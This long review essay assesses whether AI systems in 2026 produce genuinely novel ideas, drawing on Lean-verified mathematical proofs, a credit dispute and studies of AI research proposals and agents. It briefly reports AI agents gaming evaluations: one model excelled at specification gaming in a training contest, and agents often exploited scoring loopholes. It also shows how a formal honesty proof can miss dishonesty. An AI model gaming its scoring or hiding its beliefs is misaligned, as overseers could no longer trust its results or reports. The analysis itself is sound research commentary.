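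A remark by the mathematician Roman Sauer is more useful because it concerns a specific idea. Sauer had a favourite trick, used in a paper with Sabine Braun, that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding that trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions deeply creative. The trick was already known, but apparently nobody had applied it to those problems before. Sauer also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them over and over.

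Most of these results seem either to recombine known methods or to introduce new methods within a known framework, which are the first two rows of this report's novelty scale. The Riemann proof may contain a new concept, but mathematicians will have to read it to find out.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Establishing that an AI's idea had no precedent requires knowing what the AI had to work from. The September Navier–Stokes result shows how hard that can be.

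*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) traces the blowup strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They start with a fluid flow that a smooth force can produce, then add a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more extreme but hardly changes the force. They repeat this with finer and finer corrections, so that in the limit the flow blows up while the force stays smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy AI assistance, found a variant that worked for two more equations and looked likely to work for Navier–Stokes. They released their drafts sooner than planned, and OpenAI announced its own solution on 8 September.

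Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. According to Live Science, the company also says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe a wider debate about how to divide credit for the result between people and machines.

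An outsider can search the published literature for an earlier version of an idea, but not drafts, private conversations, users' prompts or the instructions that a company's staff gave its agents. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts used. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its agents could have drawn on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. The dispute makes the theorem poor evidence of an AI having an idea with no precedent, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

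### What a proof checker establishes

Most of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a program called a kernel, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

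The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide to reading such claims, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard would have people ask four things about AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the Riemann proof passed all four checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines, two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. On 25 November, people at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude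 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six proof-checking kernels accepted this version too. The extra checkers matter because Lean has had bugs that allowed a proof of 0 = 1. As of 20 November, though, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed retraction, while several without one had failed.

Computers can do nearly all of this checking, but a person who knows the mathematics still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be found. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more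 dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

Some statements are far harder to inspect. One company, Axiom, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a whole area of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main result at all. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

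A certificate also covers only the Lean proof, not any text that comes with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

A certificate doesn't provide understanding either. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that having a proof and understanding it have become separate. Mathematicians can now rely on a theorem for years before they understand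 why it is true.

### A proof about the wrong kind of honesty

In alignment, the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning could be much wider. Suppose a company wants a proof that its model is honest. "It says what it believes" is too vague for Lean, so the team uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the model treats a statement as true. For each question *x* in some set *Q*, let *a*(*x*) be the model's yes-or-no answer and *p*(*x*) the probe's reading. The team then adopts this definition:

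The model is honest on *Q* if *a*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every *x* in *Q*.

The team designs the system so that the probe's reading determines the answer. An AI correctly proves that *a*(*x*) always equals *p*(*x*), and Lean accepts the proof.

But the team trained the probe on statements that people could check. For those statements, the model's belief nearly always matches what a careful person would conclude, so the probe could have learned to track either one. Suppose somebody asks whether last night's backup worked. The log records a success, but the model has picked up other evidence that the log is wrong. If the probe learned to track what a careful person would conclude from the log, it reads "yes" and the system gives the dishonest answer "yes", even though the theorem holds.

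The theorem is still useful because it leaves only the probe in doubt, and researchers can test the probe. They could, for instance, teach a model facts that contradict what its users can see, and check which the probe matches. They can't fix the problem with a better proof, because they would need to replace *p*(*x*) with the model's actual belief, and nobody knows how to define that mathematically. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. Number theorists never faced this difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, because they already agreed on what it meant.

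### From theorems to concepts

The mathematical results make it seem less likely that a shortage of examples will stop AI from producing new conceptual work. No model had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate, and Sauer's trick turned up on problems where its inventor had never thought to use it. Alignment researchers often borrow from older fields, and an AI that can borrow from all of mathematics might well find something they have missed. It could also help directly wherever they can already state what they want proved.

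Still, mathematics is close to the best case for a model. It has centuries of worked examples, so success there is weaker evidence about a young field, and an AI can try thousands of wrong ideas because the checker rejects them. Marcus expects limited effects outside mathematics for this reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, draws a far more alarming conclusion from the same proof, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". The two disagree about how much that covers, and neither claims that it includes arguments nobody can test. A proof checker can't show how well AI judges such arguments.

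People had also asked nearly all of these questions beforehand. djbinder's count covers only open problems that were already much mentioned, so it isn't evidence of whether AI can come up with a new question or a new measure, such as PGR. The Riemann proof may yet provide some evidence about new concepts. As mathematicians work through it, they will decide which of its constructions deserve a name and are worth using in other work. Lean has already verified every line, but that doesn't settle which constructions are useful, so mathematicians will have to argue about it.

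## Are the research ideas that AI writes as new as they look?

People had already posed nearly all the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. Researchers have tested whether AI can come up with good ideas of its own by asking language models for research proposals and having experts judge them. Almost all of these studies concern proposals for research on AI.

### AI ideas won the first blind comparison

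*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts. The team recruited 104 language-processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new prompting method, which is a way of getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions. They chose from seven topics, including factuality, bias and safety. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet read papers on the same topics, wrote thousands of short ideas and discarded the near-duplicates. It then expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked them, and the team used the highest-ranked ones.

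The team had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style to hide whether a person or an AI had written them. A small test suggested that experts could then no longer tell the AI proposals from the human ones. In 298 blind reviews by 79 researchers, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. This difference was statistically significant in three tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

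The experts didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the ideas the AI ranked highest from a very large pool beat fairly ordinary ideas by good researchers.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split them into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reached 66% on the same measure. Averages over hundreds of reviews can still reveal a real difference between two groups of ideas, but one reviewer's opinion of one idea is very weak evidence.

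The agent also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates of earlier ones, and new ideas became rarer the longer it ran. In a 2022 proposal, Leike imagined picking the best alignment idea out of a million. If a model repeats itself like this, a million attempts contain far fewer than a million distinct ideas, and running it for longer adds little.

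### Experts who looked for copying found it

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 expert researchers to presume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from Si and colleagues' agent, four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system that carries out whole research projects.

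The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of the method combined two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores. After these checks, 14% of the documents had a 5 and another 10% had a 4. Including the cases in which they couldn't reach the authors raises the total from 24% to 36%.

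One of the published examples proposed building a "resonance graph" to measure how unsure a model is of its answers. The experts matched it piece by piece to a 2023 paper that describes the same object under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and that paper's authors agreed. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the reviewers were asked to do. Reviewers rating novelty compare a proposal with whatever comes to mind, so they don't recognize a familiar method under an unfamiliar name. If they have to find the source, they translate the unfamiliar terms into ordinary ones and search for those.

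But people who expect plagiarism may also see it where there is none. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also didn't examine any human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI borrows more than people do. Many respectable papers combine two or three earlier methods, and so did some of OpenAI's mathematical solutions. The problem with the AI-written proposals was that they didn't acknowledge their sources, which made recombinations of known methods look more novel than they were.

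Software did not reliably detect copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but only 51.3% when it had to find the original with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. Finding the source is therefore the harder step, and it may be harder still in alignment, where a "new" concept could come from an old philosophy or economics paper that uses different vocabulary.

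### The advantage disappeared when people did the research

A proposal can be original and still not work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the 2024 study without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers blind.

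| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse.

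The written reviews help explain the drop. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work, or said the paper would be exciting if it did. Once they had results, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to complete in the time available. Six of them included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

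The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody had the idea before. Different people did the second round of reviews, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, since the human ideas' novelty scores hardly changed. One possible explanation is that a finished paper makes it easier to see what a method amounts to, apart from its impressive name.

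This matters a lot for ideas that people can judge only on paper. Nobody could run an experiment on eliciting latent knowledge when Christiano and colleagues first described it. For ideas like that, researchers have only the first round of scores, in which the AI ideas were ahead. But Si and colleagues found that those scores mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones, and that the AI ideas reviewers had first found most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others.

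The size of the drop may not carry over to conceptual work. Much of it came from methods that performed badly, whereas concepts fail in other ways, such as leaving out the worry they were meant to capture. But reviewers may well fill in the gaps in a vague concept as generously as they did with vague methods. The nearest thing to carrying out a concept is probably to have somebody use it, by writing an exact definition or applying it to a difficult case.

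### Is an idea bad if nobody goes on to pursue it?

Another way to judge ideas is to wait and see which ones turn up in later research. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 research ideas, half of them with access to papers from before June 2023 and half without. Jiang then compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Each paper had an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × venue (1 for a top conference, otherwise 0)

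Each idea's impact score was that of the most influential paper that closely resembled it, or zero if there was no close match. A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas for novelty. Among ideas written with access to papers, the rank correlation between novelty and impact was −0.29. (A correlation of −1 means the rankings are exact opposites, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Among ideas written without access, it was −0.14, which could be chance.

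Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new, and some of the examples fit this. One proposal described a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI agents. The AI judge gave it 8 out of 10, but it matched nothing, apparently because it was too vague.

However, even a perfect judge of novelty might produce a negative correlation. Most papers take a small step from earlier work, so a very unusual idea is less likely to match a later paper. If an AI had proposed eliciting latent knowledge in the middle of 2018, the idea would probably have scored zero after 30 months, because the problem wasn't published until 2021.

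Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias". Llama's training data also runs to December 2023, six months into the period that counts as the future, so the model may have been reproducing some of the research it seemed to anticipate. We can't tell from the −0.29 alone whether the judge was wrong about novelty or the measure penalised novelty.

To find out, somebody has to judge whether the ideas that matched nothing are any good. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IdeaTaste*. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using literature up to the end of 2025, and compared these with papers published in 2026 in four areas of AI research. The proposals matched the new papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. The proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but seldom offered the same solution, and producing up to 17 times as many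 helped only a little.

Eleven reviewers then assessed 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers, and in each group half had a match on the other side. The reviewers rated how likely each was to succeed, on a scale that Zhong and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 100:

| Expected success | With a match | Without a match |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 69 | 72 |
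| AI proposals | 54 | 47 |

Human papers without a match did as well as those with one, but AI proposals without a match did worse. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities people have overlooked.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but the difference is modest. In the overall rating, AI proposals trailed the human papers by 11 points whether they had a match or not. The reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI, so the review was not very blind. Expected success is also a forecast made from a document, and that kind of judgement proved unreliable in the execution study.

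Matching human papers is also a poor guide to which model has better ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human papers and got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but its overall rating was 47, close to the human papers' 49, and it was rated higher than they were on soundness and contribution.

So the average unmatched AI idea is probably somewhat weaker than the average matched one. That doesn't settle the question for ideas with no precedent, because one major new idea among the 48 unmatched AI proposals would hardly have changed the average. An alignment team would care far more about finding that idea than about the other 47 proposals.

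### AI judges often disagree with experts about what is new

People have a lot of trouble picking out new ideas, so it would help if AI could do it. Many AI research systems already use an automatic novelty check to select which ideas to consider further.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests this on research questions, the stage before anyone has proposed a method, so it comes closer than the other studies to the top of the novelty scale. The team used AI to identify the questions that recent, highly cited computer science papers set out to answer. They gave several models the earlier work behind each paper and had them write five questions of their own.

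For 50 papers, two experts and two AI judges compared the human question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5 and chose the less obvious one. One expert chose the human question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52%. The experts found many of the AI questions too narrow, more like small changes to one of the background papers than new directions.

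Sinhahajari and colleagues then tried to detect this narrowness with software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. By that measure, the human questions were *closer* to the earlier papers than the AI questions. A question can apparently be unlike the existing literature in its wording and still be obvious to an expert, which is another reason to be wary of measures based on text similarity. The study is small, though, and the two experts agreed only 60% of the time.

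AI judges are also very sensitive to how people phrase the request. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on pairs of ideas. Adding that reviewers had found only one idea in each pair novel sometimes changed a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs and moved its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The added wording made some judges more accurate and others less. Letting the judges reason for longer or read related papers made little difference.

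Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs, each with one human idea and one AI idea. They included 25 of the pairs because their strongest AI judge had got them wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel.

The two studies compared different kinds of ideas, so this result may not contradict the 2024 one, though it points the other way. Here the human ideas came from accepted papers with some of the highest ratings in their field, whose originality no reviewer had disputed. The AI ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had one attempt, a short prompt and no reading material. In 2024 the AI had thousands of attempts and the people were not doing their best work. Whether AI or people have the more novel ideas seems to depend heavily on which ideas are compared.

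An idea with no precedent should get the highest novelty score, but AI judges do especially badly on ideas that deserve that score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports how models rated 1,381 ideas by experts, each with a human novelty score from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and almost never recognised the ideas that people had scored 1 or 5.

### Spotting a copy is easier

AI does much better when it only has to say whether an idea already exists in a given set of papers. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways to make 380 fake proposals. They also collected 400 AI-written ideas that weren't in the earlier literature but that researchers at least partly pursued in later papers. A good check should reject the fakes and keep the others.

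The check from the 2024 idea study, now running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected all 380 fakes, but it also rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later pursued. When the team removed the original papers from the check's library, so that it no longer held anything the fakes could have copied, the check still rejected 359 of the 380. Two other checks accepted nearly everything.

Gupta and Pruthi report that the same check normally removes only about 1% of an agent's proposals. Liu and colleagues ran it with a newer model, on different proposals, and with a fixed set of closely related papers instead of a search engine. Even so, a check that can reject almost nothing in one setup and almost everything in another is not much use as a measure of novelty.

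Their own check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each one with claims in earlier papers. It caught 97% of the fakes and rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later pursued. An older check, CoI-Agent, did nearly as well. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had placed each original in a set of at most 20 papers, so the checks did not have to search the whole literature for it.

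A check like this can show that no paper in its library makes the same claim. It would probably pass an alignment concept with no precedent, but also a meaningless one, so somebody would still have to decide whether the concept was any good.

### How much of this applies to current models and to alignment?

Some of these results are old by the standards of the field. The 2024 comparison, the execution study and most of the plagiarism study used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HindSight used Llama-3.3-70B. The studies from the second half of 2026 used newer models, but none used ideas from the most capable models of late 2026.

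*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how AI systems have progressed. In over 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer science researchers chose between proposals by different systems. GPT-5.1 came first, with Claude 4.5 Opus close behind, and GPT-4o ranked below newer models. The way people use a model matters too. One agent system raised DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, while the other four made it worse. The comparison included no human proposals, so it can't show whether AI has caught up with people.

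Given the mathematical results of 2026, we shouldn't infer AI's current limits from what Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't do in 2024. The findings about human reviewers should hold for longer. Reviewers overrated AI proposals that they could judge only on paper, and they missed a copied method because it had a new name. Nothing suggests that judging proposals will get easier as models learn to write more convincing ones.

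These studies hardly cover alignment. The closest test of judgement is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which uses 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched experienced safety researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most other models did little better than guessing.

The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a small test of generating ideas. Seven models tried to guess the hidden follow-up experiments in four safety papers, with up to 64 attempts each. Between them, the models recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. Five of those seven concerned a single training technique that the paper's opening result did not suggest, and revealing the first of the five hardly helped the models find the rest. With only four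 papers, this result could be peculiar to one of them, and a model that proposed a different experiment may still have proposed a good one.

Both tests concern experiments. None of the studies examines what happens when an AI proposes a new alignment concept on the level of eliciting latent knowledge and researchers try to use it.

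## When AI agents choose their own direction, do they leave known methods behind?

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the work would turn out. AI agents can now also do the work, running experiments for days with little help, so researchers can see which methods the agents try and what they do when an idea fails.

### Agents beat experts without inventing anything

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results, which is one part of research taste. They wrote eight machine-learning problems, each with a score to improve, on subjects such as choosing training data and aligning a model against adversarial prompts. They keep the problems secret so that future models can't train on them.

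The model under test only describes experiments and reads the reports. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model can't make up for badly chosen experiments with good programming. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had the same computing limit and coding assistant, and were paid to read up on the field first.

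The main score is a "compute multiplier", which compares a model with the best expert attempt at each problem:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of time taken, have improved much more slowly.

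The models did this with known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 final submissions (30 from each of 18 models) into four classes. They also labelled the experts' submissions.

| Class | Meaning | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | 20% | Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 |
| Composed | Combines known parts, each used much as published | 72% | Most submissions from runs at 0.5 or above |
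| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed part | 8% | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | Has a structural part that the literature doesn't contain | 0% | None |

They then labelled about 1,600 more experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions there either. So the models weren't inventing things and then discarding them.

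There is a trend across models, but it stops short of invention. Older models such as o1 typically found one working solution and then adjusted its settings. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in mid-2026, had more than one modified submission in 30. A forum post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar change in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable introduced innovations to an existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. (As the title indicates, Fable also excelled at gaming the rules.)

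The experts didn't invent anything either, so TasteVal gives no reason to think people leave known methods behind more often than AI does. But 24 experts are too few to rule it out. If experts invented something in one of every 20 attempts, 24 attempts would still produce no inventions 29% of the time.

The labels may also miss some inventions, because AI judges tend to underrate the ideas that people consider most original. A bigger limitation is that the tasks reward raising a score. An agent with 40 hours to do that, and known methods that still work, would often be unwise to gamble on an invention. The tasks also fix the question and the measure, so even an "invented" submission would only be a new method within a known framework. No agent could have invented a measure like PGR, the measure of weak-to-strong generalisation, because Jaffe and Sherburn had already supplied the measure.

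In a side experiment on four of the tasks, two models received no scores and no explanation of how the scoring worked. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would be. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Both multipliers fell by roughly half, though with only four tasks this could be chance.

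Other studies also found few inventions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions by AI research agents. People reviewed the ones that looked novel and judged only three to be so. Agents that departed from standard techniques had more often found a loophole in the scoring than a new approach that worked. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a study of computer-chip design, only one of the designs examined went beyond known methods, and it performed 9% worse than a standard method for deciding what to keep in a chip's fast memory.

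*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that agents running GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B sometimes reached solutions unlike those of human competitors. These solutions didn't lead to better scores, whether the agents refined the new approach or abandoned it. So even fairly old models can depart from known methods, but doing so seldom improves their results.

### What agents do when they choose the question

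In *rTaste* (2026), agents each read one paper as inspiration for new research and chose their own question. Three reviewers judged that 66% of the resulting experiments built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a direction it had only suggested. Agents also tended to choose the same experiments.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced 17 of the 19 new directions, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 produced none. About half of Opus 5.5's experiments checked the paper's claims. If those claims are wrong, checking them may be at least as useful as finding a new direction.

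Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for the same kind of convergence on a much larger scale. They collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. Five agent systems, each paired with five language models, started from sets of five related papers. Every system's instructions included a request for novelty, and one system's agents were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

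Tang and Yang measured narrowing by using software to turn each idea or paper into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their vectors. They also counted how many of the most common tenth of keywords in each field's papers from the following year appeared in the ideas.

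| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were closer together than the human papers, stayed nearer to their starting point and anticipated less of what the field went on to study. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields where they were not closer together. Four of the five models were small, but size doesn't seem to explain the results, because the large one, GPT-5.4, fell furthest behind people on the first two measures.

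Part of the gap may come from which human papers Tang and Yang chose. For the last two measures, they used papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. People often cite a paper in passing while writing about something else, which would make human research look more adventurous than it is. Similar wording is also a poor guide to originality, as the study of AI-written research questions showed.

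Like Jiang's impact score, the keyword measure can't distinguish a bad idea from one that is ahead of its time. Agent Laboratory, a system whose agents were told to be unlike anything seen before, moved almost as far from its starting papers as people did (0.382) but covered only 25% of the next year's keywords. A single plain request for a novel idea produced ideas that stayed much closer to the starting papers (0.265) but covered 33%. Agent Laboratory did worse at matching the field, but that may be because it followed its instructions.

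Unmatched proposals received lower ratings in *IdeaTaste*, by Zhong and colleagues, which suggests that departing from the field is more often a fault than a sign of originality.

A model released in 2026 might have been trained on the 2026 papers it was supposed to anticipate. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026. The older models' ideas matched human ideas about 26% as often as human papers matched one another, compared with 14% for the four newer models. Exposure to the papers should have helped the newer models, so it doesn't seem to have raised the scores much.

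They also varied how much direction the agents received. In one area, research on automating research, agents that chose freely worked on 36 different tasks, while a similar number of human papers covered 200. Agents with an assigned topic covered 125 tasks, and agents that could also read one another's proposals covered 192. But this wider range hardly increased how often the agents arrived at the same ideas as people.

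The AI proposals scored 4 points out of 100 below the human papers on presentation and 20 points below them on expected success, so a reader who judged them by presentation would have overrated them.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed in character. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented computing power and web access.

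The agents did the engineering without human help, except with a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The human researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. One agent produced a minor result of interest to alignment. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

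Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Most of the problems began when the agents had to decide which ideas to keep. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on weak evidence and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

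That mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment. An agent might try six ways to make a model misbehave, fail each time and conclude that the model is safe. In the case study, an AI reviewer noticed that six failures didn't prove the general claim, but the agent didn't fix the problem. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their work, both agents mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started over, though each had more than half of its model budget left.

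Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But they repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures.

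Newer models show some of these faults on shorter work too. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, which range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65%. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

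This preference may help explain why the agents relied on first attempts, since an agent that thinks its current answer is the best available has little reason to start again. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the case studies had plenty of warning that their papers were weak.

### Inability or habit?

Models may stay close to known methods because they can't produce good new ones. Or they may be able to but seldom do so by default, because their training and tasks reward safer choices. Developers could change that default with different instructions or further training, but an inability might last until someone builds a more capable model.

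Some of the evidence suggests that AI agents keep to known methods out of habit rather than inability. In rTaste, strong models differed greatly in how often they opened new directions, which is hard to explain by a limit they all share. Assigning topics made the proposals in *IdeaTaste* much more varied. A general inability is also unlikely because AI found new methods, or at least new uses for old ones, in the mathematical results of 2026.

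But asking for originality doesn't seem to be enough. Tang and Yang's agents were all told to be novel and still stayed close to their starting papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique that was new to them. They were measured against the improvement people had achieved with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Given thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents achieved at most 15% of that improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that they lacked the ability, though the test involved only one human invention, and a particularly good one.

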